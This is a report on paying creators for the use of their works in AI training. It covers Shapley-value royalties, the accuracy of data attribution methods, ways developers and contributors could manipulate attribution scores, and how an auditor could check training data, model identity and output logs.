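| A, B, C | 58 | 2 | 40 |
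| A, C, B | 58 | 2 | 40 |
| B, A, C | 2 | 58 | 40 |
| B, C, A | 2 | 58 | 40 |
| C, A, B | 58 | 2 | 40 |
| C, B, A | 2 | 58 | 40 |
| Average | 30 | 30 | 40 |

Out of €1,000, each cookbook gets €300 and the manual gets €400. Under leave-one-out, the cookbooks would score 2 each and the manual 40, so the manual would get about €909.

The Shapley value divides the credit equally between the duplicates, whoever wrote the recipes first, because it measures what a source adds to a model, not who deserves to own the source. If B is a plagiarised copy of A, the plagiarist gets €300. Without B, A would have earned about €592, so A's author loses nearly half of her royalty and the manual's author loses almost nothing.

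*An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) bases royalties on the Shapley value. It defines the value of a set of sources, v, as the logarithm of how likely a model trained on them is to generate the customer's picture or text, relative to a model trained without any of them. Each owner's royalty share is their Shapley value divided by the total for all owners, with negative values set to zero.

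In one experiment, researchers treated Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt as the owners to be paid. They took a model trained on other artists' paintings and fine-tuned it on different combinations of the four. A picture in the style of Van Gogh earned the most for Van Gogh, as one would hope. In a similar test with text, a medical abstract earned the most for a collection of medical abstracts, while European Parliament proceedings had a negative value.

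In a test with logos, the four owners were Sprite, Starbucks, Vodafone and Google, and the researchers requested a Coca-Cola logo. The four received nearly equal shares, which Wang and colleagues consider sensible because none had a special claim. But each share is a contribution divided by the total, so the shares don't show that all four contributions were small. If the full royalty is still due, each company gets about a quarter of the money for a logo it contributed very little to.

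The scheme can also set the developer's share by treating the developer as one more participant, without whom no model exists. If the sources don't overlap, the developer gets half. With the two overlapping cookbooks and the manual, the developer gets 59 per cent, the manual 20, and the cookbooks about 10 each. Authors whose works overlap therefore divide the credit with each other and also lose more of it to the developer.

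#### Too many models

The scheme requires 16 models for four owners, one for each possible combination of owners, and more than a million for twenty. Wang and colleagues therefore expect it to work best with a few owners. To save money, a platform could calculate shares for a random sample of sales and apply the average to its total income, much as the British Library scales up a sample of loans.

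They also point to In-Run Data Shapley, a method that Wang developed with other researchers, which estimates the values during a single training run. Farchy and Blain call it promising but note that it measures how much data helps a model in general, not how much it contributed to a particular output. They regard the Shapley value as ideal in theory and prohibitively expensive at scale. (They also describe influence functions as an approximation of it, but those functions approximate leave-one-out.)

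### Tests on language models

Researchers usually test an attribution method in one of two ways, according to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026). They check whether its scores predict how models retrained on random subsets of the training data will behave, as Deng and colleagues did, or whether it ranks known sources first.

Attribution methods for text have often done badly on the second kind of test. Sindlinger and colleagues cite work by Ruis and others on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which a document that supported the fact in an answer appeared among the 500 highest-scoring documents in only 30 to 55 per cent of cases. In another study, a gradient method called TrackStar was worse than an ordinary keyword search at finding passages that stated a fact.

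The scores may still be right, because a model might learn that Warsaw is the capital of Poland from a thousand news stories that mention the two together without stating the fact.

Sindlinger and colleagues designed a cleaner test. They divided a training set into passages that contain a certain fact or grammatical pattern and passages that don't. They trained one model on the whole set and another only on the passages without it. If only the first model learned the fact or pattern, it must have learned it from the passages that contain it, so a good attribution method should rank those passages highly.

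Researchers tested three gradient methods on models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. High-scoring passages were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the fact or pattern in question. How often they contained it depended on the method, the size of the model and what the model had learned. The methods are therefore more useful to a researcher trying to understand a model than to a fund that has to choose between two authors.

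The test is harder to set up for a poem or an essay. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* points out that such text may combine facts, style and structure that no single training example contains. One substitute is to train the model a little more on the top-scoring examples and see whether the output becomes more likely. But this shows the effect of training on a work again, not the effect of the original training, which a royalty is supposed to pay for.

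#### The cost for a large model

Gradient methods take much less computation than retraining the model for each work. Training consists largely of computing gradients, so scoring a whole training set takes very roughly as much computation as one more pass over it. If 10 trillion tokens are split into 10 billion passages, and each passage's compressed gradient has 4,000 two-byte numbers, the gradients take up 80 terabytes. A large AI company could afford that, though it would probably score only a sample of its outputs.

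Small research groups can't do this, so the evidence on large models is thinner. Sindlinger and colleagues scored samples of about 5 million sentences. *LoRIF* compares a newer method, also called LoRIF, with LoGra on a 70-billion-parameter model, using another AI model to rate the top-scoring training example from 1 (irrelevant) to 5 (nearly identical to the output or a direct source). LoRIF averaged 2.91 and LoGra 2.24. These ratings measure relevance, which can differ from influence, as the hidden influencers in music showed.

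### Works that score highly for everything

Several studies have found that attribution methods rank the same few training examples among the most influential for almost any output. If payments depended directly on these rankings, the owners of those examples would collect money for almost everything customers generated.

*Functional Dependency beyond Similarity*, from November 2026, splits each score into three parts:

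score = global part + group part + specific part

The global part is the training example's average score over all outputs. The group part is its average score within a cluster of outputs with similar scores, minus the global part. The specific part is the rest. Suppose a drum loop scores 4 and 2 for the two outputs in one cluster and 1 and 1 for the two in another. Its global part is 2. Its average in the first cluster is 3, so its group part there is 1. The score of 4 is therefore the sum of a global part of 2, a group part of 1 and a specific part of 1.

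The researchers fine-tuned four music models on 30,000 ten-second segments and scored them for 480 outputs. This is how much of the variation in scores came from the first two parts:

| Method | Global | Group |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn (gradients at several stages of training) | 14–65% | 13–24% |
| Plain comparison of gradients | 11–40% | 11–21% |
| LoGra | 6–13% | 7–10% |
| TRAK | 2–4% | 3–5% |
| Random scores | 0.2% | 2% |

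The choice of attribution method strongly affects how much money would go to the same works regardless of the output. Methods that correct for curvature are much better at avoiding this problem. The shares published by Deng and colleagues are consistent with this pattern, since they imply that, with LoGra, about 480 different pieces ranked first across the 500 outputs.

The global part reflects a real effect, since the segments with the highest global scores helped the model in general. When the researchers retrained the model without the top tenth of these segments, the outputs taken together became less likely than when a random tenth was removed. The paper suggests that the global part is closer in scope to a general payment for training than to a royalty on one song.

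A royalty paid only on the specific part would depend on how the researchers group the outputs. When they grouped by genre instead of by similar scores, between 20 and 57 per cent of the 50 highest-scoring segments changed. Neither grouping is obviously right, so a fund would have to pick one, and many musicians' payments would depend on the choice.

### When a royalty is worth the risk

In July 2026, several of the researchers behind *Computational Copyright* returned to the subject with a less optimistic result. Zhang and colleagues ask what contract a music platform should offer when it knows that its scores are inaccurate. They score each creator's whole catalogue rather than single songs. In symbols, the fixed fee plus royalty described earlier is:

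payment = f + ρ × â × π

f is a fixed fee, ρ the royalty rate, â the catalogue's measured contribution and π the platform's revenue.

Their first result is that a platform interested only in profit should offer no royalty at all. Suppose a musician would accept a fixed €1,000 a year. If noisy scores make her income swing between €500 and €1,500, she may want an average of €1,100 to put up with the risk. The platform gets the same songs and pays €100 more for them. (In this version of the model the songs already exist, so a royalty can't encourage her to write better ones.)

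A royalty makes sense only if someone also wants payments to follow contributions, for example a government or an auditor. In that case, the best rate is:

ρ = I / α, but never below 0 or above 1

α measures how much the creator dislikes risk. I, which the paper calls informativeness, measures how well the scores track the truth:

I = Cov(â, a*) / Var(â)

where a* is the true contribution. In words, I is how much the true contribution rises, on average, when the measured one rises by one unit. If the scores contain only random error, and the true contribution varies as much as the error does, I is 0.5. With α at 2, the royalty rate is then 25 per cent of the revenue that the scores assign to the catalogue. If the error varies twenty times as much as the truth, the rate is 2.4 per cent and nearly all of the payment comes from the fixed fee.

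Royalties suit creators whose influence a platform can measure precisely, and fixed fees suit the rest. The paper then measures how many creators belong in the first group.

#### Twenty-two artists

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned an audio model, Stable Audio Open, on 475 tracks by 22 artists. They then trained it 22 more times, leaving out a different artist each time, and checked how much worse each version predicted 200 generated clips. They used the results as each artist's true contribution and compared them with the scores from two methods, EKFAC (a form of influence function) and D-TRAK (a version of TRAK for this kind of model).

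| | EKFAC | D-TRAK |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the truth | 0.050 | 0.054 |
| Ordinary correlation with the truth | 0.188 | 0.177 |
| Typical size of scores, relative to the truth | 7,966 | 5.25 |
| Artists whose scores move the wrong way | 6 | 3 |
| Artists with more signal than noise | 0 | 1 |

A rank correlation of 0.05 means that, given two artists, the method picks the more influential about 52 per cent of the time.

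The two methods rank artists about equally well, but their scores differ by a factor of more than a thousand. If artists were paid from a fixed pool, a factor that applied equally to all of them would cancel out. If the developer paid a price per unit of influence, that factor would multiply its bill, so a contract would have to name the method and fix its scale. The factor also differs between artists, which distorts their shares even in a fixed pool.

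When an artist's scores move the wrong way, the measured contribution tends to fall as the true one rises. The only artist whose scores contain more signal than noise seems to be a classical musician with 31 tracks. This musician would qualify for a royalty under D-TRAK if not too averse to risk. Under EKFAC, the scores for what appears to be the same catalogue move the wrong way.

A second experiment tested LoGra and TRAK on written melodies and chords by 100 pop artists. Neither method produced scores precise enough to base a royalty on for any artist. Across both experiments, fixed fees were best for nearly everyone. Zhang and colleagues estimate that existing audio methods achieve about a tenth of the benefit of perfect measurement. To achieve half, the signal-to-noise ratio would have to improve by a factor of 25 to 40.

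These are small experiments, and real music generators train on far more than 475 tracks. One artist's catalogue would be a much smaller part of the data, and its influence would probably be harder to measure. Large catalogues had stronger effects in the experiment. If a label's catalogue is treated as a single catalogue, artists signed to the biggest labels may be the first whose influence can be measured precisely enough to pay royalties, while independent musicians would get the fixed fee.

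In the model, when platforms compete for exclusive catalogues, the one with the most precise scores can offer creators the best contract. A trailing platform gains nothing from a small improvement, because it still loses the creator to the leader, so it has little reason to invest unless it can overtake the leader. If a platform offers everyone the same contract, musicians with distinctive styles tend to leave first, since they often have better offers elsewhere and their music is the hardest to replace.

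### Whether influence is too diffuse to divide

Better methods may not be enough if no individual work has much influence to measure. A 100,000-word novel makes up one hundred-millionth of a training set of 10 trillion words. For this reason, and because of the cost of measurement, Farchy and Blain see no role for attribution in general models.

Some of what a model learns also has no particular source. Sindlinger and colleagues describe an experiment by Misra and Mahowald, who removed every phrase like "a beautiful five days" from a model's training data. The model still learned to handle such phrases from related ones, so nobody could credit the ability to a particular author.

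Even highly ranked works can have small effects. In the November 2026 music study, removing the 10 per cent of segments with the highest global scores, rather than a random 10 per cent, made each unit of generated sound about 0.1 to 1.9 per cent less likely. The models had already trained on other music, which presumably made up for most of the loss.

A fund could measure the influence of whole catalogues instead of single works, because small contributions add up. A publisher with 50,000 books has a much larger effect on a model than a novelist with one, and the fund could leave the publisher to divide the money. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, removing an artist's catalogue made the model worse in 97.6 per cent of 4,400 comparisons, so the contributions were real even though the scores measured them badly. The publisher would still face the difficulty of measuring small contributions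 when deciding what to pay each novelist.

Another reply is to average over many outputs. If the random error in a score is a thousand times the size of the contribution, averaging over a million outputs reduces the error to the size of the contribution, and a popular chatbot produces that many quickly. This works only for errors that differ from one output to the next. If a method always undervalues poetry, the average will be precise but still too low.

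Attribution is more promising for specialised models, as Farchy and Blain also think. For a model fine-tuned on the work of four illustrators, the 16 training runs that the Shapley value requires could be worth doing.

A fund might also accept a rough formula for dividing its money, as library schemes do. The sampling errors in British public lending right tend to even out over the years if the sample of libraries rotates. But a musician whose attribution scores have the wrong sign would be underpaid every year until someone changed the method.

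## Experiments in which developers or creators shift the measured influence

The errors in attribution scores described so far are accidental. Once payment depends on the scores, developers and creators both have a reason to change them, and researchers have begun to test how much each side could change them.

### A developer that trains more on the paid books

Keating and colleagues tested whether a developer could lower its bill without breaking any rules. They trained a small language model on the 20 most downloaded books on Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books. They treated 15 of the books as if the developer owed their authors money and the other five as free, and repeated the experiment with five different choices of free books.

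The model then continued 200 passages, ten from each book. At five points in each continuation, an independent attributor ranked every training example by influence, and the top 1,000 shared the money equally. Deng and colleagues had proposed this rule for music. The developer didn't know which method the attributor used and never saw a score. It couldn't alter the books or submit a different model for measurement.

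At first the authors received 72 cents of every dollar, close to their 75 per cent share of the books. Keating and colleagues then trained the model further on the paid books. In two stronger versions they also made it "unlearn" the free books by training it to predict them worse.

| Extra training | Authors' share, TRAK | Authors' share, LoGra | Accuracy on unseen text from paid books | Judge picks the right book |
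|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 cents | 72 cents | 68.1% | 67.4% |
| On the paid books | 65 cents (−9.1%) | 67 cents (−6.9%) | 60.5% | 82.4% |
| Same, with mild unlearning of free books | 47 cents (−35.8%) | 61 cents (−15.3%) | 58.0% | 79.2% |
| Same, with stronger unlearning | 26 cents (−62.5%) | 60 cents (−16.7%) | 48.4% | 82.1% |

Accuracy here means how often the model correctly predicts the next character. The judge, another AI model called GPT-4o, had to name the book that each continuation most resembled.

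Some authors lost far more than average. In the strongest case under TRAK, the worst-hit author's share fell by 88.6 per cent, from 13 cents to about one cent. In a smaller demonstration, the researchers trained a model on two scripts, *Star Wars* and *Romeo and Juliet*. George Lucas's share fell from 45 cents to 10, although the model still wrote about Luke and the Death Star.

### Why a well-learned book earns less

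TRAK and LoGra both compare gradients, and a passage that the model already predicts well has a small gradient because there is little left to correct. Suppose the gradients of a paid passage and a free one point in the same direction as the output's gradient and have lengths 3 and 2. If payment is proportional to the scores, the paid passage gets 60 per cent. Further training on the paid passage then halves its gradient to 1.5, and unlearning the free passage doubles its gradient to 4. The paid passage's share falls to 27 per cent, even though the model has learned more from it.

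A gradient roughly describes what the model could still learn from a passage, while a royalty is supposed to pay for what the model has already learned from it.

A developer could therefore cut authors' pay without meaning to. Extra training on good licensed books is an ordinary way to improve a model, and it would be hard to prove that the developer did it to save money. An innocent reason for unlearning free books is harder to find, though Keating and colleagues argue that a developer could defend it as a way to make the model rely more on the authors' work.

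### What a test on a large model would have to show

The experiment is preliminary. The model has about 11 million parameters, and the results have no error bars. They cover two attribution methods and only English novels, plays and scripts. Keating and colleagues plan tests on models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, at least 700 times as large.

The bigger weakness is the model's quality. Extra training on the paid books should have made the model better at predicting unseen passages from them, but made it worse. The researchers suspect overfitting. The judge's results don't settle whether the training improved the model's writing, because a model that has memorised characteristic phrases from *Moby-Dick* can sound more like Melville while writing worse prose.

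A developer wouldn't accept that loss for the money at stake. The developer in the earlier example has €2 billion in revenue and a €100 million bill for training data. Cutting the bill by 62.5 per cent would save it 3.1 per cent of revenue, and cutting it by 16.7 per cent would save 0.8 per cent. A model whose accuracy had fallen from 68 to 48 per cent would surely lose customers worth more than that.

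A convincing test would have to show that authors' pay falls while the model stays as good at the tasks customers pay for. It would need several runs with different random seeds and a comparison with models given the same amount of extra training on a mixture of all the data. Otherwise, the drop in pay might be noise or an effect of further training in general.

It would also have to check the scores against retraining. Keating and colleagues infer from the style of the output that the authors' books still matter, but they didn't train a model without them to see what changed. If the extra training had really made the output less dependent on those books, a lower payment would be correct.

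Finally, the small model trained on the same 20 books 41 times. Large models train on much of their text only once or a few times, so they may learn fewer passages well enough for those passages' gradients to shrink this much.

### If free books can't earn credit

The developer gains in this experiment only because credit for free books lowers its bill. With a pool of €1 million, the authors' total would drop from €720,000 to €260,000. If the scheme excluded free books from the denominator, as suggested earlier, the authors would get the full €1 million in both cases.

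This change removes the main motive but doesn't make the scores reliable. If the averages apply to the worst-hit author, that author's share of the money paid to authors fell from about 18 per cent before the attack to about 6 per cent after it. With a pool reserved for paid books, the other authors would receive the difference.

Some developers would still care who gets the money. A developer might own a publisher, or have promised a record label a certain income in return for a cheap licence. If the publisher's share of the €1 million rose from 10 to 15 per cent, the developer that owned it would get back another €50,000. A scheme could exclude works that the developer owns, but a side deal with a label is much harder to find.

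In *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024) tested this kind of favouritism on simple image classifiers. The developer picked a training image and adjusted the model until that image ranked first for influence. This worked for 64 to 88 per cent of the images, depending on the dataset, and reduced accuracy by no more than 3 percentage points. They also prove that some training examples have influence scores that no adjustment of the model can change.

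They also tried giving the chosen image extra weight in training instead. With the same limit on lost accuracy, this moved at most 10 per cent of the images into the top 300 and none into first place. This fits Keating and colleagues' explanation, since extra training on an example makes its gradient smaller.

This developer had a big advantage over the one in the book experiment because it knew the attribution method and optimised directly against it. The classifiers had at most about 206,000 parameters, so the result is weak evidence of how well anyone could favour a particular label in a large music model.

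A developer might also look ahead to the next negotiation. Estonia enlarged its lending fund after a study of actual loans. If a government similarly based the size of an AI pool on the influence of paid works, a developer would again gain from making that influence look small.

### Creators who alter their work

Creators can also exploit this property of gradients, by submitting work that the model predicts poorly. *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024), by a different team from the one that proposed the Shapley-value royalty, tested this. In most of the tests, one contributor supplied 100 of the 11,000 training images, after changing them too slightly for people to notice. For each image that the model classified, the 100 most influential training images earned money.

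| What the contributor can do | Share after the changes, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Train imitations of the developer's model | 2.1 to 4.6 times |
| Only query the developer's model | 1.9 to 6.4 times |
| Only query the model, with text instead of images | 2.6 times |

The paper's abstract describes some of these results as inflation "by at least 200%", but the figures are ratios, so the smallest is roughly a doubling. Random changes of the same size had little effect. In a larger test with 60,000 images, the two kinds of attack multiplied the contributor's share by about 20 and 6.

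Two simple countermeasures failed. The researchers added cropped and distorted copies of all the images to the training data and, separately, paid only when the model's answer was correct. With either measure, the contributor still earned 2 to 8 times the original share.

Changes to text are harder to hide. The text experiment replaced up to 15 characters in a passage, and the model processed only 64 characters at a time, so a reader would probably notice. A novelist has little reason to add typos to a book for a royalty. But a company that supplies millions of training documents that nobody reads could alter them cheaply.

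A developer that pays per unit of influence would have a reason to check for altered work, while one that pays into a fixed pool could leave the checking to the other creators.

#### When contributors train part of the model

In some projects, contributors keep their data and train the model on it themselves. Hospitals might do this with patient scans, for example. Each contributor sends its changes to the model's parameters to a central server, which combines them. In *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026) gave one of ten participants in such a project a way to add synthetic images, mostly of categories missing from its own data.

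Across all nine combinations of dataset and model, the manipulating participant rose from last place to between second and seventh. In the most successful case, it reached second place and its share of the credit rose from 5.5 to 16.8 per cent. Participants that already ranked high gained little. A standard defence that discards unusual updates caught the manipulator in at most 2 per cent of rounds, while picking a participant at random would have caught it in 10 per cent.

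Some of this may not be cheating. Gao and colleagues describe the model's accuracy as preserved, but the changes ranged from a loss of 4 percentage points to a gain of 7. Where accuracy rose, the synthetic images may have helped, and the participant may have earned some of its extra credit. The other participants could still object to paying for images that any of them could have generated.

These results apply more directly to hospitals than to novelists, who would normally hand over a text rather than train part of a model.

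### Copies and false names

A much simpler method is to submit the same work twice. *A Marketplace for Data* (2018) gives an example in which two sellers offer equally valuable data and each has a Shapley value of one half. If one of them sells a second copy under another name, that seller's combined share rises to two-thirds, though the model is no better.

The same thing happens with the two overlapping cookbooks and the car manual from the earlier example. Suppose cookbook A's author registers an exact copy of it under a second name. The money comes from a pool of €1,000, except in the row with a price of €10 per unit:

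| Rule | A before | A and its copy | B before | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | €300 | €393 | €300 | €207 |
| Leave-one-out | €45 | €0 | €45 | €48 |
| Banzhaf value, price per unit | €300 | €300 | €300 | €160 |
| Banzhaf value, share of the pool | €300 | €349 | €300 | €186 |

Like the Shapley value, the Banzhaf value averages a work's contribution over every possible set of other works, but it counts each set equally. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) proves that copying a work raises the copier's total under the Shapley value when works overlap, and that the first copy adds the most. It also proves that copying does not raise the total under the Banzhaf value or leave-one-out.

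The Banzhaf value protects a payer who owes a price per unit. But the table shows that the copy still raises A's share of a fixed pool, because it reduces B's score while A's total stays the same.

Under leave-one-out, anyone who gets a second copy of a book into the training data reduces the author's payment to nothing, because removing the original no longer changes the model. The author has no reason to add a copy, but someone who dislikes the author does.

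#### Splitting a work into parts

A contributor can also gain by splitting its data between two names, without copying any of it. Suppose a translation model needs both a collection of English sentences with Welsh translations and a dictionary, and neither is useful alone. The two owners get half each. If the first owner registers the English sentences under one name and the Welsh translations under another, the model needs all three parts, so each name gets a third and that owner collects two-thirds.

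From an example of this kind, Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, prove that no rule can pay every registered name its exact Shapley value and also prevent people from gaining by using several names. If n owners hold data that is worthless unless complete, one who splits their part among k names multiplies their payment by:

nk / (n + k − 1)

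With eight contributors, one of them using three names, the payment to that contributor would be multiplied by 2.4, but real data is rarely interdependent enough for this. In an experiment with eight contributors, splitting data among three names multiplied the payment by 1.60, and copying some of the data as well raised the multiple to 1.74.

### What the defences give up

Burnat and Davidson's defence is to group near-identical examples and calculate one score for each group. In their main experiment, this cut the gain from copying under false names from 1.74 to 0.96, so the copier did slightly worse than an honest contributor. The gain from splitting stayed at 1.61 because the parts don't resemble each other.

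It is hard to decide how similar two works must be to count as one. A high similarity threshold treats reworded copies as separate works, while a low one merges the work of independent authors, who must then share a single payment. The right threshold also differs by medium. For photographs, a threshold of 0.90 or higher removed the gain from copying, but for news text it had to be 0.90 or lower.

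Mistaken grouping can increase the cheat's payment. In the cookbook example, software that detects A's copy would probably put B in the same group, since the two books are nearly identical. If the three names then shared the group's money equally, A's author would collect about €395, slightly more than with no defence. In one of Burnat and Davidson's tests, a loose threshold raised the gain from splitting from 1.60 to 1.84.

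Other researchers change how the scheme measures value. *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) tested this approach with handwritten digits. When value was measured by the model's accuracy, a party that submitted up to four copies of its data gained at an honest party's expense. With a different measure, both parties received the same amount regardless of the number of copies. The test had only two real parties and one simple task.

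A scheme could also take account of who came first. Under the rule in *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024), the original creators keep the whole value of their data, and someone who repackages it receives only the value that the new version adds. If cookbook A came first, its author would get €580 and B's author €20. That is fair if B is a plagiarised copy, but harsh if B's author spent years testing similar recipes without seeing A. The rule also needs reliable dates, because a plagiarist who registered first would get the €580.

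Preventing splitting requires knowing who is behind each name, through identity checks or linked bank accounts, for example. These measures cost money and reduce privacy, and a writer with good reasons to publish anonymously may prefer to go unpaid. A registration fee would help without revealing anyone's identity, because each extra name adds less to the total payment than the one before. But a €20 fee that matters little to a company with a thousand accounts would take the whole payment of a poet who earns €20 a year.

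A scheme could also stop paying by influence. Zhang and colleagues recommend fixed fees for nearly all musicians because the scores are so noisy, and a fixed fee gives a developer no reason to shift the scores, at least until the contract comes up for renewal. However, dropping influence from the payment formula doesn't protect against false names. In Burnat and Davidson's experiment, an equal payment for every registered name let a contributor with three names collect 2.4 times as much, a bigger gain than under the Shapley value. An equal payment for every example made splitting pointless, but copying under false names still multiplied the payment by 1.77.

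## What an audit of AI usage payments would need

With a price per unit of influence, creators lose money when the count is too low, so they have a reason to check it. If the count behind a €100 million bill is 10 per cent too low, 100,000 authors lose an average of €100 each, which wouldn't pay for much of an auditor's time. A collecting society that represents them all could afford to investigate.

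Under a levy, the state or the fund would check the developer's revenue, and creators would be suspicious of each other's shares of the money. Under a fee per work, the dispute would be over what was in the training data, because the developer would save a fee on every book missing from its list of works used.

| Payment rule | Who would press for an audit | What the auditor must see |
|---|---|---|
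| Price per unit of influence | Creators | List of eligible works, training data, deployed model, logs of outputs |
| Levy, divided by influence | The state or the fund for revenue; creators for the shares | Revenue accounts, plus everything in the row above |
| Levy, divided by library loans or radio plays | The state or the fund for revenue; creators for the shares | Revenue accounts and the existing counts |
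| Fee per work | Owners whose works are missing from the list | List of works with identifiers, training data |

Developers would sometimes want an audit too, for example to catch altered works or to prove that they didn't use a particular book.

### What the auditor has to see

Revenue is the most familiar part, since accountants already check it, although bundled subscriptions would complicate a levy.

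A list of works is harder to compile. The same novel may be in the training data as an e-book, a pirated scan and a long extract on a fan site, and the auditor has to recognise all three and know who owns the rights. Kochetkov (2026), in *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI*, cites a British government report acknowledging that files can lose the information that identifies their creators. The World Intellectual Property Organization's *Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Interchange*, launched in March 2026, brings together technical experts on matters such as identifiers, metadata and watermarks. It doesn't set legal standards, so a law or a contract would still have to oblige developers to keep an identifier attached to a work.

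Developers often treat their training data and models as trade secrets. Kochetkov proposes that they record each work they take in, the legal basis for using it and the date. A qualified third party would inspect the record, and the public would see only aggregate information.

The auditor must also confirm that the model it inspects is the one that served customers. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, point out that a provider could run a smaller model than it advertises. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation was done correctly without revealing the private data used in it, can rule this out. Such a proof takes nearly 15 minutes for one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over about 2,000 tokens. That is far too slow for every answer, but an auditor could demand proofs for 100 answers chosen at random, which would take about 25 hours. If 5 per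 cent of answers came from a different model, the check would catch at least one of them more than 99 per cent of the time.

Logs of outputs contain people's private conversations. In the copyright litigation against OpenAI, a court ordered the company to hand over 20 million chat logs with users' identities removed, and accepted OpenAI's own software for removing those identities. This protects users but leaves the developer in charge of preparing the evidence.

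Alternatively, the auditor's software could score the outputs on the developer's computers and release only a total for each work. Secure hardware could make this more trustworthy. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes processors that run a program in isolation and let someone elsewhere verify which program is running, even if an attacker controls the rest of the computer.

A developer could still leave the outputs that would cost it the most out of the log. To test for this, an auditor could pose as an ordinary customer, ask questions about eligible works and check that the answers appear in the log. If the developer left out a tenth of such answers, an auditor who asked 50 questions would find at least one missing more than 99 per cent of the time.

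The cost of an audit matters most for small schemes. A €200,000 audit would take a fifth of the €1 million that GPT-NL's contributors might share in the earlier example, but less than 0.1 per cent of a €300 million levy.

Full access wouldn't guarantee correct payments. In Keating and colleagues' experiment, authors lost money even though an independent party had authentic data and the right model. An auditor can confirm that everyone followed the agreed method, but the method may still measure influence badly.

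### How many outputs to sample

An auditor would probably score a sample of outputs, much as the British Library long sampled loans, and the same formula gives the error. Suppose attribution is perfect and each output earns money for one work. A work with a millionth of total influence then appears about once in every million sampled outputs. A standard error of 10 per cent requires about 100 appearances, and therefore about 100 million outputs. The 20 million logs in the OpenAI case would give an error of about 22 per cent if each contained one output.

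| Share of total influence | Outputs needed for a 10% standard error |
|---|---|
| 5% (a large publisher) | 1,900 |
| 0.1% | About 100,000 |
| One millionth | About 100 million |
| One hundred-millionth | About 10 billion |

If influence were proportional to length, a 100,000-word novel in a training set of 10 trillion words would fall roughly in the last row.

An audit needs fewer outputs if the payment for each one is split among many works. With an equal split among the 1,000 most influential works, a work that earns a millionth of the total is among them for one output in 1,000, so 100,000 outputs are enough. But the influence scores then have to be meaningful down to the thousandth work, because a larger sample can't correct scores that are mostly noise at that rank.

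Conversations also make sampling less efficient, as clusters of loans do. If people typically ask ten questions in a row about the same poem, an auditor who samples whole conversations needs about ten times as many outputs as one who samples outputs individually.

Measuring whole catalogues rather than single books helps the most. If each of a publisher's 50,000 books has a millionth of total influence, the catalogue has 5 per cent, which the auditor can measure with 1,900 outputs. But an author with one self-published book has no group to join unless a collecting society forms one.

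Measuring over a longer period also reduces the error. If the auditor scores 10 million outputs a year, the error for a work with a millionth of total influence is about 32 per cent for one year but 10 per cent over ten years. The scheme could pay a provisional amount each year and correct it later. However, developers replace their models so often that a ten-year average would mix many different models.

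An auditor can also sample some kinds of output more heavily. Suppose a Welsh poet's work affects only answers in Welsh, which make up one in 1,000 answers. Her millionth of total influence is then a thousandth of the influence on Welsh answers, so a sample of 100,000 Welsh answers would be enough. The scheme would scale the Welsh results back down before dividing the money, as the British Library scaled its sample region by region.

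A payment threshold would keep the scheme from paying sums that are mostly sampling error. With 10 million sampled outputs, it might pay only works that turn up at least 100 times, which excludes nearly everything below a hundred-thousandth of total influence. Carrying small balances forward would be fairer. Once a work has turned up 100 times, over however many years, the error in its estimated share is about 10 per cent.

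### Checking what a model was trained on

An auditor who has only the developer's list of works needs some way to find out whether it is complete.

#### Marking works before publication

*Perturb Your Data* (Shetty, Haque and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called SPECTRA. An AI model writes several paraphrases of a document. The software chooses one that is about as predictable as the original to a second model, which has never seen the text, and the owner publishes that paraphrase instead of the original. If a developer trains on the published version, that version becomes more predictable to the developer's model relative to the unpublished original. A statistical test looks for this change across a whole collection.

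The researchers tested SPECTRA on models they trained further on 5 billion tokens. Each marked collection had 500 samples and made up less than 0.001 per cent of the training data. SPECTRA detected every collection the models had trained on and raised no false alarms.

The method suits some owners much better than others, because a publisher of product descriptions might be willing to release a paraphrase but a poet wouldn't. The method also requires the probabilities that the model gives to each word, which the developer of a closed model might reveal only to a court-appointed expert. As Farchy and Blain note about marking in general, it can't be applied to models that have already been trained.

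*Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) describes a technique that inserts marks between the author's words without changing them. A registry gives each owner a unique mark made up of a cue and a reply. The auditor enters the cue into the model and checks whether it favours the right reply over decoys. A collecting society could run such a registry. But a developer that cleaned unusual characters out of its text would presumably remove the marks too, perhaps without knowing they were there.

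#### Testing for works without marks

Membership tests are meant to detect from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data. They are hard to evaluate because texts in the training data often differ in date or style from texts outside it, and a test may pick up that difference instead.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, avoided this problem with an experiment on OLMo 2 1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters. They formed 7,814 pairs of similar documents and randomly chose one document from each pair to add to the last 50 billion tokens of pretraining. The model's makers had already published a version trained on the same data without the additions, so the researchers could compare the two models.

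Documents that the model saw once became slightly more predictable on average, but the effect varied too much to identify individual documents. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of unused documents, the test correctly flagged 3.8 per cent of used ones. Refining the score and setting a separate threshold for each type of document raised this to 31.4 per cent. Both results depend on the nearly identical comparison model, which a real auditor would not have. Without a comparison model, the tests did little better than chance.

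Suppose authors submit 1,000 documents, half of which the developer used. At the 3.8 per cent detection rate, the test flags 19 used documents and five unused ones, and misses 481. To deter a developer from leaving a used work off its list to avoid the fee, the fine would have to be more than 26 times the fee. A fine that heavy is hard to justify when about a fifth of the flagged documents were not used. At a detection rate of 31.4 per cent, a fine of a little over three times the fee would be enough.

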